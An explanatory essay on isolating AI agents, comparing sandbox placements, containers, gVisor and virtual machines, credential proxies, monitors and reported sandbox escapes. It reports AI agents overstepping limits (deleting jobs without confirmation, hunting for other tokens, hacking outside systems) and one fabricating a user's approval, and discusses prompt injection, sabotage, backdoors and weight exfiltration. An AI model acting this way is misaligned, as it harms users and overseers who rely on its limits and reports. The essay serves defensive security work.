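# Where to draw the isolation boundary between an AI agent's reasoning and its actions

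## The parts of an agent and the places a boundary can go

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, taking actions through tools until a task is done. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026): an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool can be a command line, a file editor, a web search or a calendar. The model itself produces only text. To take an action, such as running a command, it writes a structured request called a tool call, which another program has to read and act on.

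Producing the text, reading it and acting on it are separate jobs, and they can happen on separate machines. A builder who wants to limit what an agent can damage has to choose where to put the isolation boundary, the line across which one part of the system cannot read, write or send except through a controlled interface. The damage may start with a mistake by the model or with prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads, or pasted in by a deceived user, make it serve an attacker. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for people who run the company's coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of a README file containing unusual instructions, which the agent might follow in ways its operator never expected. The position of the boundary does much to determine what security people call the agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do with the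 access it has.

### Three machines

People who worry about misbehaving agents now use a description from Buck Shlegeris's 2024 post for Redwood Research, *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*. Shlegeris was describing agents that do AI research inside an AI company. He thought the people he talked to kept confusing different threats because they had no clear picture of which computer did what, and he divided the work among three computers.

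The inference server holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that define the model. It takes in text and returns text. It usually runs on specialised chips, and many services in the company share it.

A second server runs the loop. It keeps the agent's context and memory, calls the inference server, reads the reply, and carries out or forwards the actions specified in it. Shlegeris called this the scaffold server. The more common term in 2026 is "harness".

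The third, his execution server, is where the agent's code runs and produces its results. It should be a sandbox, a restricted environment where code can reach only what the builder has provided. Builders usually make sandboxes from containers or virtual machines. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, network and other processes but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and the processor's hardware keeps it separate from the host.

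Lab documentation from 2026 draws a similar split. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates the harness from the sandbox and the session log, and OpenAI separates the harness from what it calls compute. Neither lab discusses the inference server at length, presumably because customers use it only as a remote service.

### One task, machine by machine

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a private code repository and push the change to the service that hosts the code. Suppose also that the inference server, the harness and the sandbox are three different machines. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar task, adding a feature and opening a pull request, as an example of how much of an agent's work lies outside the model.

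The request reaches the harness first. The harness builds a prompt from the developer's words, standing instructions and a description of each tool. It also opens the session log, the lasting record of every model call, tool call and result. The harness holds the conversation, the log and a key for the model service. Often it can also access a credential for the repository. A credential is any password, key or token that proves the right to use a service. Harnesses don't always keep such a complete log. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects and found no explicit record of security events in 40% of them.

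Next, a fresh sandbox starts and copies the repository, which is private, so the copying needs a credential. A crude design puts the token in the sandbox. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* describes a hosted version of Claude Code in which the sandbox is a cloud virtual machine and the GitHub credentials never enter it. Instead, a credential proxy, which is a program outside the sandbox, adds them to requests on the way to GitHub. In both designs, the sandbox now holds the source code, which may itself be worth stealing, and any secrets people left in it. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, these are usually configuration files with API keys, cloud credentials and private keys.

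The harness then sends its prompt to the inference server, which holds the model's weights. Nothing else in the task needs them. The server also processes the conversation but doesn't have to store it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, sends the whole history with every call, so each request is self-contained and the working copy stays with the harness (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The server returns more text, in this case a tool call to run the test suite.

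Next, the harness reads the reply. Nothing has happened outside the model yet, so this is the natural place for a safety check, as Redwood Research's post points out. The harness can use a weaker but more trusted model to check whether the command looks safe. Depending on the result, it runs the command, holds it for a person to review, or discards it and gets another. A monitor is any person, program or second model that watches the agent's actions and can flag or stop them. A monitor in this position depends on the harness being secure, because an agent that could edit the harness could remove the check.

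The command goes to the sandbox, which runs the tests. The sandbox holds the repository, the installed packages and the test output, and it doesn't need the conversation or the log. Running the tests means running whatever code is in the repository and all its dependencies. The output returns to the harness, which adds it to the log and to the next prompt. Text from a stranger's package has then reached the model, which is one way prompt injection happens.

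The loop repeats while the model reads files, proposes an edit and reruns the tests. Bolin says that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Some will need the network, perhaps to download a package. Network traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. The builder can restrict it with an allowlist, a list of the only destinations it may reach.

Some tool calls run outside the sandbox. The harness may handle a web search itself, or pass a request to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. In Codex, the sandbox covers only the built-in command-line tool, and according to Bolin, MCP servers are responsible for their own guardrails. If the developer has connected an MCP server to the company's issue tracker, the agent can write to the tracker no matter how strict the sandbox is.

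The last step is to push the finished change from the sandbox to the code host, which requires a credential and permission to send the request out of the sandbox. A tutorial from NVIDIA shows that these are separate requirements. The user asks Claude Code, running in a sandbox, to write a small script and push it to GitHub, and pastes an access token into the conversation when the agent asks how to authenticate. The push still fails because the sandbox's default policy allows reading from GitHub but blocks writing, so the proxy rejects the request before it reaches GitHub's servers. Once the policy allows the push, the change goes through, the model writes a closing message, and the harness shows it to the developer.

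### Which machine is "the machine"?

When an agent uses three machines, "the machine the agent runs on" can mean at least three things, and which one a person means matters a good deal for security.

Shlegeris gives the example of a Claude agent on his own laptop. The harness and the agent's commands run on the laptop, but the weights are in Anthropic's data centre, to which the laptop has no special access. To steal its own weights (weight exfiltration, or copying a model's weights out of the servers meant to hold them), the agent would have to break into the data centre from outside, like any other hacker. The passwords saved on the laptop are much more exposed, because the agent's commands run there. Saying that "the agent runs on the laptop" is therefore misleading about the risk to the weights, although it is correct about the risk to the passwords.

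When an agent runs inside the company that trained the model, its sandbox may have a connection to the inference service, and Shlegeris thinks some research will probably need model weights on the execution server itself.

The parts of an agent can also run on machines owned by different companies. A commenter under *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* who works for a start-up that builds agents reported using this architecture, with other companies owning both the inference machines and the execution machines. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes an option in which Anthropic runs the loop while the commands run on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI lets the customer choose who runs the harness. Its *Sandbox Agents* covers the case where the customer's application runs it, and points to another product for those who want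 OpenAI to run it. A company can therefore honestly say that its agent works on its own servers even if only the files are there and the conversation is not.

On Shlegeris's laptop, the harness and the commands share a computer. The 2024 post described this as a habit of small deployments and predicted that separate machines would be the norm, even among careless people, because separating the two was already standard. Shlegeris wrote in a later comment that the separate-machine design describes cloud agents well, but not agents that people run on their own computers, such as Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI. He still expects those agents to move towards it as people run more agents at once and give them longer tasks.

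Of the 70 projects in Hu's survey, 17% ran commands with no isolation and another 45% used only a separate process with basic limits. Another 31% used containers, and 7% used WebAssembly, a format that lets a host program control in detail what a piece of code may do. These are public projects, mostly open source, and an AI company's internal systems may well be stricter, so the figures don't refute Shlegeris's claim, which was about agents inside such companies. But builders can use them to judge what isolation to expect from an off-the-shelf framework.

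Some of this is just convenience, and it can cause problems even when nobody is attacking. The research company Sakana AI ran code written by its "AI scientist" directly on the machine that ran the harness, while advising others to use containers. The agent once started too many processes, and another time it used so much disk space that it crashed the computer.

But there is also an argument for letting the agent change its harness. Another reader of the 2024 post suggested that an agent might discover halfway through a task that it lacked a tool, and could then add one by editing the harness. People have since tried this. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, can install add-ons written by strangers or modify its own code. Pirch and colleagues found that in many agents of this family, the model, harness, tools, memory and file access all operate in one zone of trust.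 A builder who starts from such a system has to add the boundary themselves.

### Three placements

The boundary can go around the whole agent, including the harness, the commands and the files. Chase (2026), in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, calls this "Agent IN Sandbox" and lists as an advantage that it mirrors the way developers already work on their own machines. Every configuration in Anthropic's deployment guide also puts Claude Code inside the sandbox, container or virtual machine. The model's weights normally stay outside the boundary, on a remote inference server, so the boundary must have at least one opening for calls to the model.

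The boundary can instead go around the tool calls only. The harness stays outside and sends commands in, which Chase calls "Sandbox as Tool". IronClaw, a relative of OpenClaw, runs individual tools in WebAssembly, except those it reaches through an MCP server. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, another relative, launches the entire agent in a sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, kept both the loop and the code it ran inside a virtual machine. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Anthropic later moved the loop out and left the code execution in.

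The builder can instead leave the agent where it is and put the boundary around the network and the credentials. An allowlist limits where traffic may go, and a credential proxy keeps the keys. The agent can still read or damage every file within its reach, but it cannot send those files to a destination off the list or copy a key it never had. *SideKernel* (2026), a sandbox design for coding agents on Apple's macOS, separates this problem from that of protecting the host computer. Its "south boundary" protects the host's running programs and any files the user has not shared with the sandbox. Its "north boundary" is between the sandbox and every other machine, and is meant to keep data from leaving the sandbox and to stop a hostile agent from using it as a base for attacks on others.

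For the repository task the placements sort things as follows.

| Boundary around | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| The whole agent | Harness, conversation, commands, copy of the repository, often the session log | Weights; the repository credential, if a proxy holds it |
| The tool calls only | Commands, copy of the repository | Weights, harness, conversation, session log, checks on proposed actions; the repository credential, if the harness or a proxy holds it |
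| The network and credentials | Whatever is on the agent's machine, files and programs included | Weights, the repository credential, every destination not on the allowlist |

The harness is either inside or outside a given sandbox, so a builder has to choose between the whole-agent and tool-call placements. The network-and-credential boundary works with either, and deployments often add it. Claude Code on the web pairs its virtual machine with the proxy that holds the GitHub credentials. Anthropic's deployment guide describes a container with no external network, whose only way out is a local connection to a proxy on the host. The builder can set that proxy to enforce an allowlist, add credentials and log the traffic. NemoClaw combines its whole-agent sandbox with network filtering. Of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, only NemoClaw applied such filtering to all its channels.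 IronClaw's list of permitted addresses covered its tools but not every channel. Pirch and colleagues consider partial filtering weak because an attacker can switch to an unfiltered channel.

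## First step: list what must be protected, and from whom

To choose among these placements, a builder needs to know what the agent could damage and how the damage might start. A virtual machine around a coding agent is a strong boundary, but it does not protect an access token that the builder has copied into the machine.

### Six things to protect

Model weights matter most to the company that trained them, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's safeguards. Most builders use a remote model, so they can leave weights off their list.

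Credentials belong on almost every list. Pirch and colleagues point out that assistants like OpenClaw need keys for the model service, logins for the user's accounts and access to local files. A leaked credential also exposes whatever it opens, and it can leak without anyone trying to steal it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agent misbehaviour, which includes a case where an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

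User data, such as source code, documents and customer records, can leak in the same accidental way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it.

Computing resources are easy to forget because they hold no secrets. In another incident at Anthropic, the same check caught Claude after it tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of containers on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

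Other people's systems also belong on the list. An agent with network access can delete a colleague's branch or attack a stranger's server. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside systems.

The list should also include monitors and logs. An agent that can turn off logging or edit its own permission settings could damage everything else on the list without anyone noticing.

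### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by where they start: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. A user may intend harm, or may carelessly ask the agent to skip an annoying check or run a destructive command the user doesn't understand. External attackers can use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the harness and proxies.

Model misbehaviour is any harmful action that nobody asked for. The agent may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. It may be "overeager", trying to help but going beyond what the user authorised. For example, one agent at Anthropic hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The model may also be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said when it introduced auto mode that it had not seen this in practice. Better models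 make fewer mistakes, but they are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

The categories overlap. In a phishing exercise at Anthropic, the attacker's instructions reached the agent through a deceived employee, so the attack involved both an outsider and a user's mistake. A builder doesn't always have to decide which category a threat belongs to, because some protections, such as keeping a credential out of the sandbox, help against all three.

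### Lowering the chance of a failure, or capping its size

The risk of deploying an agent depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training, approval prompts and automatic review mostly reduce the likelihood, while an isolation boundary limits the possible damage. Anthropic argues that failures have become less likely, but that the possible damage is growing because people give more capable agents more access. It held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because it judged the possible damage too great.

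Small probabilities also add up. If an agent takes 1,000 risky actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A low failure rate per action is enough when the worst outcome is a broken build, but not when it is a stolen copy of the weights, which nobody can take back.

Written instructions can make a harmful action less likely, but they can't block it. In one test described in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's report on the model's testing), the model received a reminder that any deletion needed the user's confirmation in the current turn. It quoted the reminder in its reasoning, treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient, and deleted 120 jobs.

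*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a small study, compares written rules with an enforced gate. With a neutral rules file and no gate, agents crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs. When there was a gate, it denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. The agents' own restraint kept such attempts rare, but one agent tried a destructive calendar command with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate stopped it, refusing the command seven times.

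### How well do the alternatives work?

**Approval prompts.** Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before letting it write files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and its August 2026 figure is 97%. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands that users are right to approve, so neither figure measures how many dangerous actions get through.

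Anthropic tested that separately with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, and people may be more careful when they have something to lose. But that wouldn't explain why refusals were less common later in a session, which looks like fatigue.

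On resistance to prompt injection, Anthropic cites a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. The second figure is the better guide wherever an attacker can keep trying.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15 on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark consists of 1,804 attacks that worked across many models. For most other companies' leading models, the rate after 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan gathers such attacks through competitions, including one in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Every model was successfully attacked at least once,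 according to Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*.

Those benchmarks use fixed attacks, but Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of the attempts succeeded, or 12.80% with an extra safeguard that inspects tool results. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because real attackers usually can't rehearse on their target. It also found that, without the extra safeguard, every success came through Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a cybersecurity filter is triggered. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That result is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but a builder deploys the whole service, including the fallback model.

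Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second model that reads the user's messages and the proposed tool calls and blocks actions it considers dangerous or unauthorised. Anthropic says this model catches about 83% of overeager actions and blocks about 0.4% of benign commands.

These two figures come from different data. The 83% is based on only 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions, of which about nine got through, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 0.4% is the share blocked among 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff. On a third set of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, Anthropic measured a miss rate of 5.7%.

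More recent test results vary widely. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown its paid testers. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it with deliberately malicious actions, auto mode missed 12% of them, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. The equivalent mode in OpenAI's Codex let through 5.83%. Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned against an older Claude model, so its Claude result is weak evidence of how auto mode would handle an attacker who adapts to the current models.

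*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. The automatic reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation. The benchmark is ambiguous on purpose. A typical request asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, but the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. When the researchers stated the rules, the reviewers approved 8–26% of the same actions.

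The higher figures matter to anyone who plans to rely on automatic review because real users also leave things out, even though a reviewer can't fairly be faulted for breaking a rule it never received. Anthropic's own analysis suggests the same weakness, since in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

Willison remains unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are non-deterministic. He wants a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections. Anthropic doesn't really disagree, since it describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox and not a substitute for one.

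### What a boundary leaves to judgement

The best argument for keeping approval and review is that a boundary applies the same rule to every use of the access it grants. If the agent may push to a repository, the boundary lets through both a bug fix and a backdoor. In one case Anthropic describes, a user's files left Claude Cowork through an address that the allowlist correctly permitted.

In another case, a user at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A boundary that let the agent assign roles would have allowed this assignment, but auto mode blocked it because the role didn't match the request.

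Boundaries can make this kind of judgement easier by leaving people fewer decisions to make. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although some of the rejected plans may just be poor. The company still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

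### The same design in two places

The design for the earlier repository task put the harness outside the sandbox, the commands inside it, and the repository credential in a proxy. If an AI company used the same design for an agent that runs machine-learning experiments, the list of what must be protected, and from whom, would change a lot.

| Asset | Agent fixing a test in a private repository | Agent doing research inside an AI company |
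|---|---|---|
| Model weights | On another company's inference server | On the company's own servers, perhaps including the execution server |
| Credentials | Repository token, secrets left in the code | Accounts for the cluster, data stores and internal services |
| User data | Source code | Research code, training data, unpublished results |
| Monitors and logs | Session log, review of the finished change | The same, plus any monitoring code the agent works on |
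| Computing resources | One sandbox | A shared cluster running other people's jobs |
| Other people's systems | Code host, users of the software | Colleagues' experiments, future models and their users |

For the repository agent, the most likely problems are a prompt injection in a dependency and a change to a branch that goes beyond the task. The builder can limit much of the damage by removing secrets from the copied files and giving the proxy a credential that works only for this repository.

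For the research agent, model misbehaviour deserves much more weight. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, which considers eight ways a model could cause serious harm. For some of these, the model would have to cross a boundary, for example to copy its own weights out or set up a lasting unauthorised deployment of itself inside the company. Others would look like ordinary work and use only the access the model needs for its job, such as doing safety research badly on purpose, hiding a backdoor in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. Sandboxing does little to prevent those, so somebody has to check the work. One of Anthropic's risk reports lists AI-assisted review of code changes alongside weight security and sandboxing.

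Shared computing resources also give the agent a reason to interfere with other jobs. In one case from Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1, an experiment needed computing power that another job was using. Deleting that job required the user's explicit approval, and the model fabricated a quotation from the user approving it. Anthropic saw the model get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, but a company running agents all day produces many completions.

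The attackers are different too, because an AI company attracts people who want its models, and some of them may already have accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. The contractors took no weights or customer data, but a company that lists only outsiders and misbehaving models as threats would have missed them.

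## Putting the whole agent inside the boundary

The simplest option is to put the whole agent inside the boundary and let out only requests to the model and traffic the builder has approved. Anthropic's deployment guide describes versions of this setup ranging from a light sandbox on a laptop to a virtual machine for a company that serves many customers.

In the repository task, the agent can read files, edit them and run tests inside the boundary. Only calls to the inference server, any package downloads and the final push have to cross it.

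Anthropic's example of a hardened container gets only the code and one connection to a proxy from the host. Its system files are read-only, and its temporary directories disappear when it stops. The agent runs as an ordinary user with 2 gigabytes of memory and at most 100 processes. That process limit would have contained the runaway processes at Sakana AI.

The code is read-only in this example too, which suits an agent that reviews code but not one that fixes it. For an agent that edits files, Anthropic suggests an overlay file system, which saves the agent's changes in a separate layer. The builder can inspect that layer, then apply or discard it.

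People can also supervise an agent less closely when the whole agent is inside the boundary. Anthropic publishes a ready-made development container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without a person approving each action.

Putting the harness inside also protects the host from faults in the harness. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, opening a stranger's repository ran code from it. Anthropic changed Claude Code to ignore a project's settings until the user trusts the folder. A sandbox around the whole agent would have kept the repository's code away from the rest of the machine, but a sandbox around only the agent's commands would not have, because the harness itself ran the code at start-up.

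### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

The strength of the boundary depends largely on what the sandbox shares with the host. Programs rely on the kernel for almost everything except pure computation, and they make system calls to ask it to open a file, start a process or send data. If the sandboxed code and the host use the same kernel, a flaw in that kernel may let the code escape the sandbox.

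An operating-system sandbox shares the most with the host. The agent's processes run directly on the host, and the operating system blocks their access to files and network destinations that the builder hasn't listed. Anthropic's open-source version uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. It needs no container image or network configuration and slows the agent down very little. Anthropic considers it a big improvement for many individual developers and automated builds, and suggests gVisor or a virtual machine for anyone who needs stronger isolation from the kernel.

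A container's system calls also go straight to the host's kernel. Anthropic rates the strength of containers as "setup dependent" because the builder controls how much access they allow. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks about 44 system calls by default, and a custom profile can block more. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute used its SandboxEscapeBench to test whether models could break out of containers. The institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that models reliably escaped through common misconfigurations, but none solved the hardest scenarios.

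gVisor is a program that handles most of a container's system calls itself, so that few of them reach the host's kernel. Malicious code would have to find a flaw in gVisor first, and even then it would have only limited access to the real kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, its chat service. Each session gets its own container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only as long as the session.

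How much gVisor slows an agent down depends on the work. Anthropic puts the slowdown at about 0% for pure computation and says simple system calls take about twice as long. Work that opens and closes many files can become 10–200 times slower. This matters for coding agents, because installing packages and running tests can touch thousands of files.

Suppose a test run takes 60 seconds and spends 5% of that time opening and closing files. If that part becomes 10 times slower and the rest stays the same, the run takes 60 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 10) = 87 seconds. If it becomes 200 times slower, the run takes about 11 minutes. The published ranges alone aren't enough to choose between these technologies, so a builder should time the agent's real workload.

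A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly compromise the host. It still shares the hardware and the hypervisor with the host. The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and imitates devices such as disks. Anthropic warns that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends heavily on the hypervisor and the imitated devices.

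Firecracker, a hypervisor for very small virtual machines, leaves out the devices it doesn't need. It can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead. A thousand of these machines would add less than 5 GiB of overhead to the memory the agents themselves use.

| Technology | What it shares with the host | Strength, as Anthropic rates it | Documented cost |
|---|---|---|---|
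| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, and the files the rules allow | Good, with secure defaults | Very low |
| Container | The kernel, and any folders the builder mounts | Depends on the setup | Low |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel, and any mounted folders | Excellent if set up correctly | From about 0% on computation to 10–200 times slower on heavy file opening and closing |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, hypervisor, and any mounted folders | Excellent if set up correctly | High in general; Firecracker starts in under 125 ms with under 5 MiB of overhead |

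The mounted folders and any software the builder writes to connect the sandbox to the outside deserve as much attention as the isolation technology. Anthropic found its hypervisors and gVisor dependable across its products, but an allowlist proxy it had written itself failed. Before launching code execution in claude.ai, Anthropic had focused its security review on the newer parts around gVisor, because well-funded attackers had already been testing gVisor for years.

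### OpenShell and NemoClaw

NVIDIA has published another design that encloses the whole agent. OpenShell is a general environment for running agents, and NemoClaw packages OpenClaw and several other agents to run inside it.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a system that divides control between a gateway outside the sandbox and a supervisor inside it. The gateway stores the rules and creates the sandbox, using Docker or Podman (container software), Kubernetes (which manages containers on a cluster) or a virtual machine. The supervisor fetches the rules, applies the restrictions on files and processes, and only then launches the agent, as a process with fewer privileges than the supervisor has.

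From then on, the agent's ordinary network traffic goes through a proxy, which checks the destination and the program that sent the request. The supervisor sends the sandbox's logs to the gateway, and if it can't fetch new rules, it keeps using the last ones that worked. An operator can change the network rules while the agent is running, but changing the restrictions on files or processes requires creating a new sandbox.

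NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* argues that the harness should start inside the boundary, instead of already running and calling the sandbox as one of its tools. NVIDIA argues that a control isn't effective if the agent can decline to use it. It also thinks the harness is a poor place for a security guarantee because harnesses are increasingly designed for people to modify. In OpenShell, plugins, MCP servers and tools start inside the same boundary as the harness. Subagents get their own sandboxes, with limits they can't exceed.

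This is a good argument against an optional sandbox, but it is weaker against a harness that runs outside the sandbox and can execute commands only by sending them there, because the agent then can't opt out. NVIDIA's point about MCP servers is harder to answer. If the issue-tracker server from the repository task runs inside the sandbox, its requests have to go through the same proxy as everything else.

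NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes how NemoClaw applies the design to OpenClaw. The agent can write only to its own directory and a temporary one. Its requests to the model contain a placeholder key, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real one. NemoClaw also adds a short description of the sandbox's rules to the agent's context before each turn, so the agent can accurately tell the user when a rule has blocked something.

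A reviewer would want to check two details in the installed version. The first is where the proxy runs. The NemoClaw document places it in the gateway's container, but the general OpenShell description places it inside the sandbox with the supervisor, where it is only as safe as the restrictions on the agent's process. The second is whether the sandbox runs inside the gateway's container, as it does in the NemoClaw layout. In that layout, the agent and the store of real credentials are in separate containers but share a kernel.

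Some credentials do enter the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview*, some messaging connections, such as a WhatsApp account paired by QR code, keep their session credentials there.

Pirch and colleagues tested NemoClaw in May 2026, two months after its first release. They tried 16 attacks on each of four agents and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked on plain OpenClaw. NemoClaw stopped five of them:

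- overwriting the agent's core files
- changing its configuration
- reading secrets from its environment
- collecting stored credentials
- fetching an arbitrary web address

Of the other 11 attacks, ten had targets inside the sandbox. An attacker could, for example, alter the agent's memory, tamper with its log files, or read data belonging to another user of the same agent. In the remaining attack, the agent used a permitted messaging service to message people it was not supposed to contact. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw without modifying it, so OpenClaw's internal weaknesses unsurprisingly remained. The pattern is still useful to a builder because it shows that the sandbox worked well at its boundary but did very little to protect what was inside.

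Altered memory may also outlast the sandbox. When an operator rebuilds a sandbox in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, the agent's complete home directory and workspace are transferred to the replacement. This preserves the user's work, but probably also anything an attacker wrote there. Builders who want a clean start after an incident need a way to rebuild without the old files or to inspect them first.

### The three designs of Claude Cowork

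Claude Cowork has used both a whole-agent boundary and a split design, so the two can be compared directly. Anthropic explains that developers can usually judge whether a shell command is safe to approve, but most of the office workers who use Cowork can't. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that was always on and didn't depend on the user's judgement.

The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. According to Anthropic, the machine had access only to the folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's credentials stayed in the host's password store. For each session, the virtual machine got a limited token that could be cancelled without affecting the user's own access. The agent loop ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user, with no indication that it was in a sandbox.

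In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the restrictions. A persuasive prompt injection, or a user who is tired of approving requests, can get that process to run a command without the restrictions. This could not happen in Cowork's first version, which had no outer process that could grant an exception.

But if the virtual machine failed to start, the user couldn't use Cowork at all, and Claude couldn't help find out what was wrong. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it updated. Some also needed to work with programs on the host, such as databases.

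### Did moving the loop cost any security?

Anthropic says moving the loop had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still controls which files and network destinations the agent's code can reach.

This seems right for code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, when the virtual machine can't start, file and web tools keep working, but shell commands and code execution report that the workspace is unavailable until the machine recovers. Even though a process now exists outside the virtual machine, code doesn't fall back to running on the host.

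However, the split design moved much more than the loop onto the host, which now also reads and writes files in the folders the user has connected, fetches web pages and runs local MCP servers. Permission checks in the Cowork application now control what these functions can reach. If a bug in those checks let the agent request a file outside the connected folders, the file would be exposed, because on the host the application can open anything the user can. In the first version, as Anthropic described it, the same bug would have been harmless because the virtual machine had no access to the file. Anthropic has found that software a company builds itself is often the weakest part.

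MCP servers are a larger exception. Anthropic treats local MCP servers like any other software the user chooses to install, and lets a company's administrators disable them. This policy is reasonable, but it replaces a technical boundary with somebody's decision about what to trust.

Moving the loop also had a security benefit. Code in the virtual machine can no longer edit the harness, because the harness isn't there. A malicious package could damage the connected folder but couldn't rewrite the program that reads Claude's replies. "Minimal" is a fair description of the downside if the main worry is hostile code, but it understates the downside if the worry is a flaw in the application's permission checks or a bad MCP server.

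Researchers published two reports of problems with Cowork's virtual machine in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how the security firm Armadin found a way to take full control inside the sandbox on Windows and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic did not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. Such an attacker can probably read the user's files anyway. Still, the finding means the virtual machine's limits hold only if the host is free of hostile software, and the split design runs more of the agent's software on the host.

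In the other, more serious report, the company Accomplish AI showed that the agent could leave the virtual machine on a Mac and read and write files all over the computer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. The virtual machine had a writable connection to the Mac's entire file system. Only its administrator account was supposed to use that connection, but a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let ordinary code gain the account's powers. Accomplish AI estimated that the problem had exposed about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally on macOS.

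The hypervisor may have worked as designed, since Cowork configured it to share those files. Where the loop ran probably made little difference, because both designs relied on the virtual machine to keep code away from the host's files. A useful check for reviewers is what the virtual machine's administrator account could reach, assuming that code inside will eventually gain control of it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, and people who still run Cowork locally remain exposed unless they tighten the configuration, for instance by restricting what the virtual machine shares.

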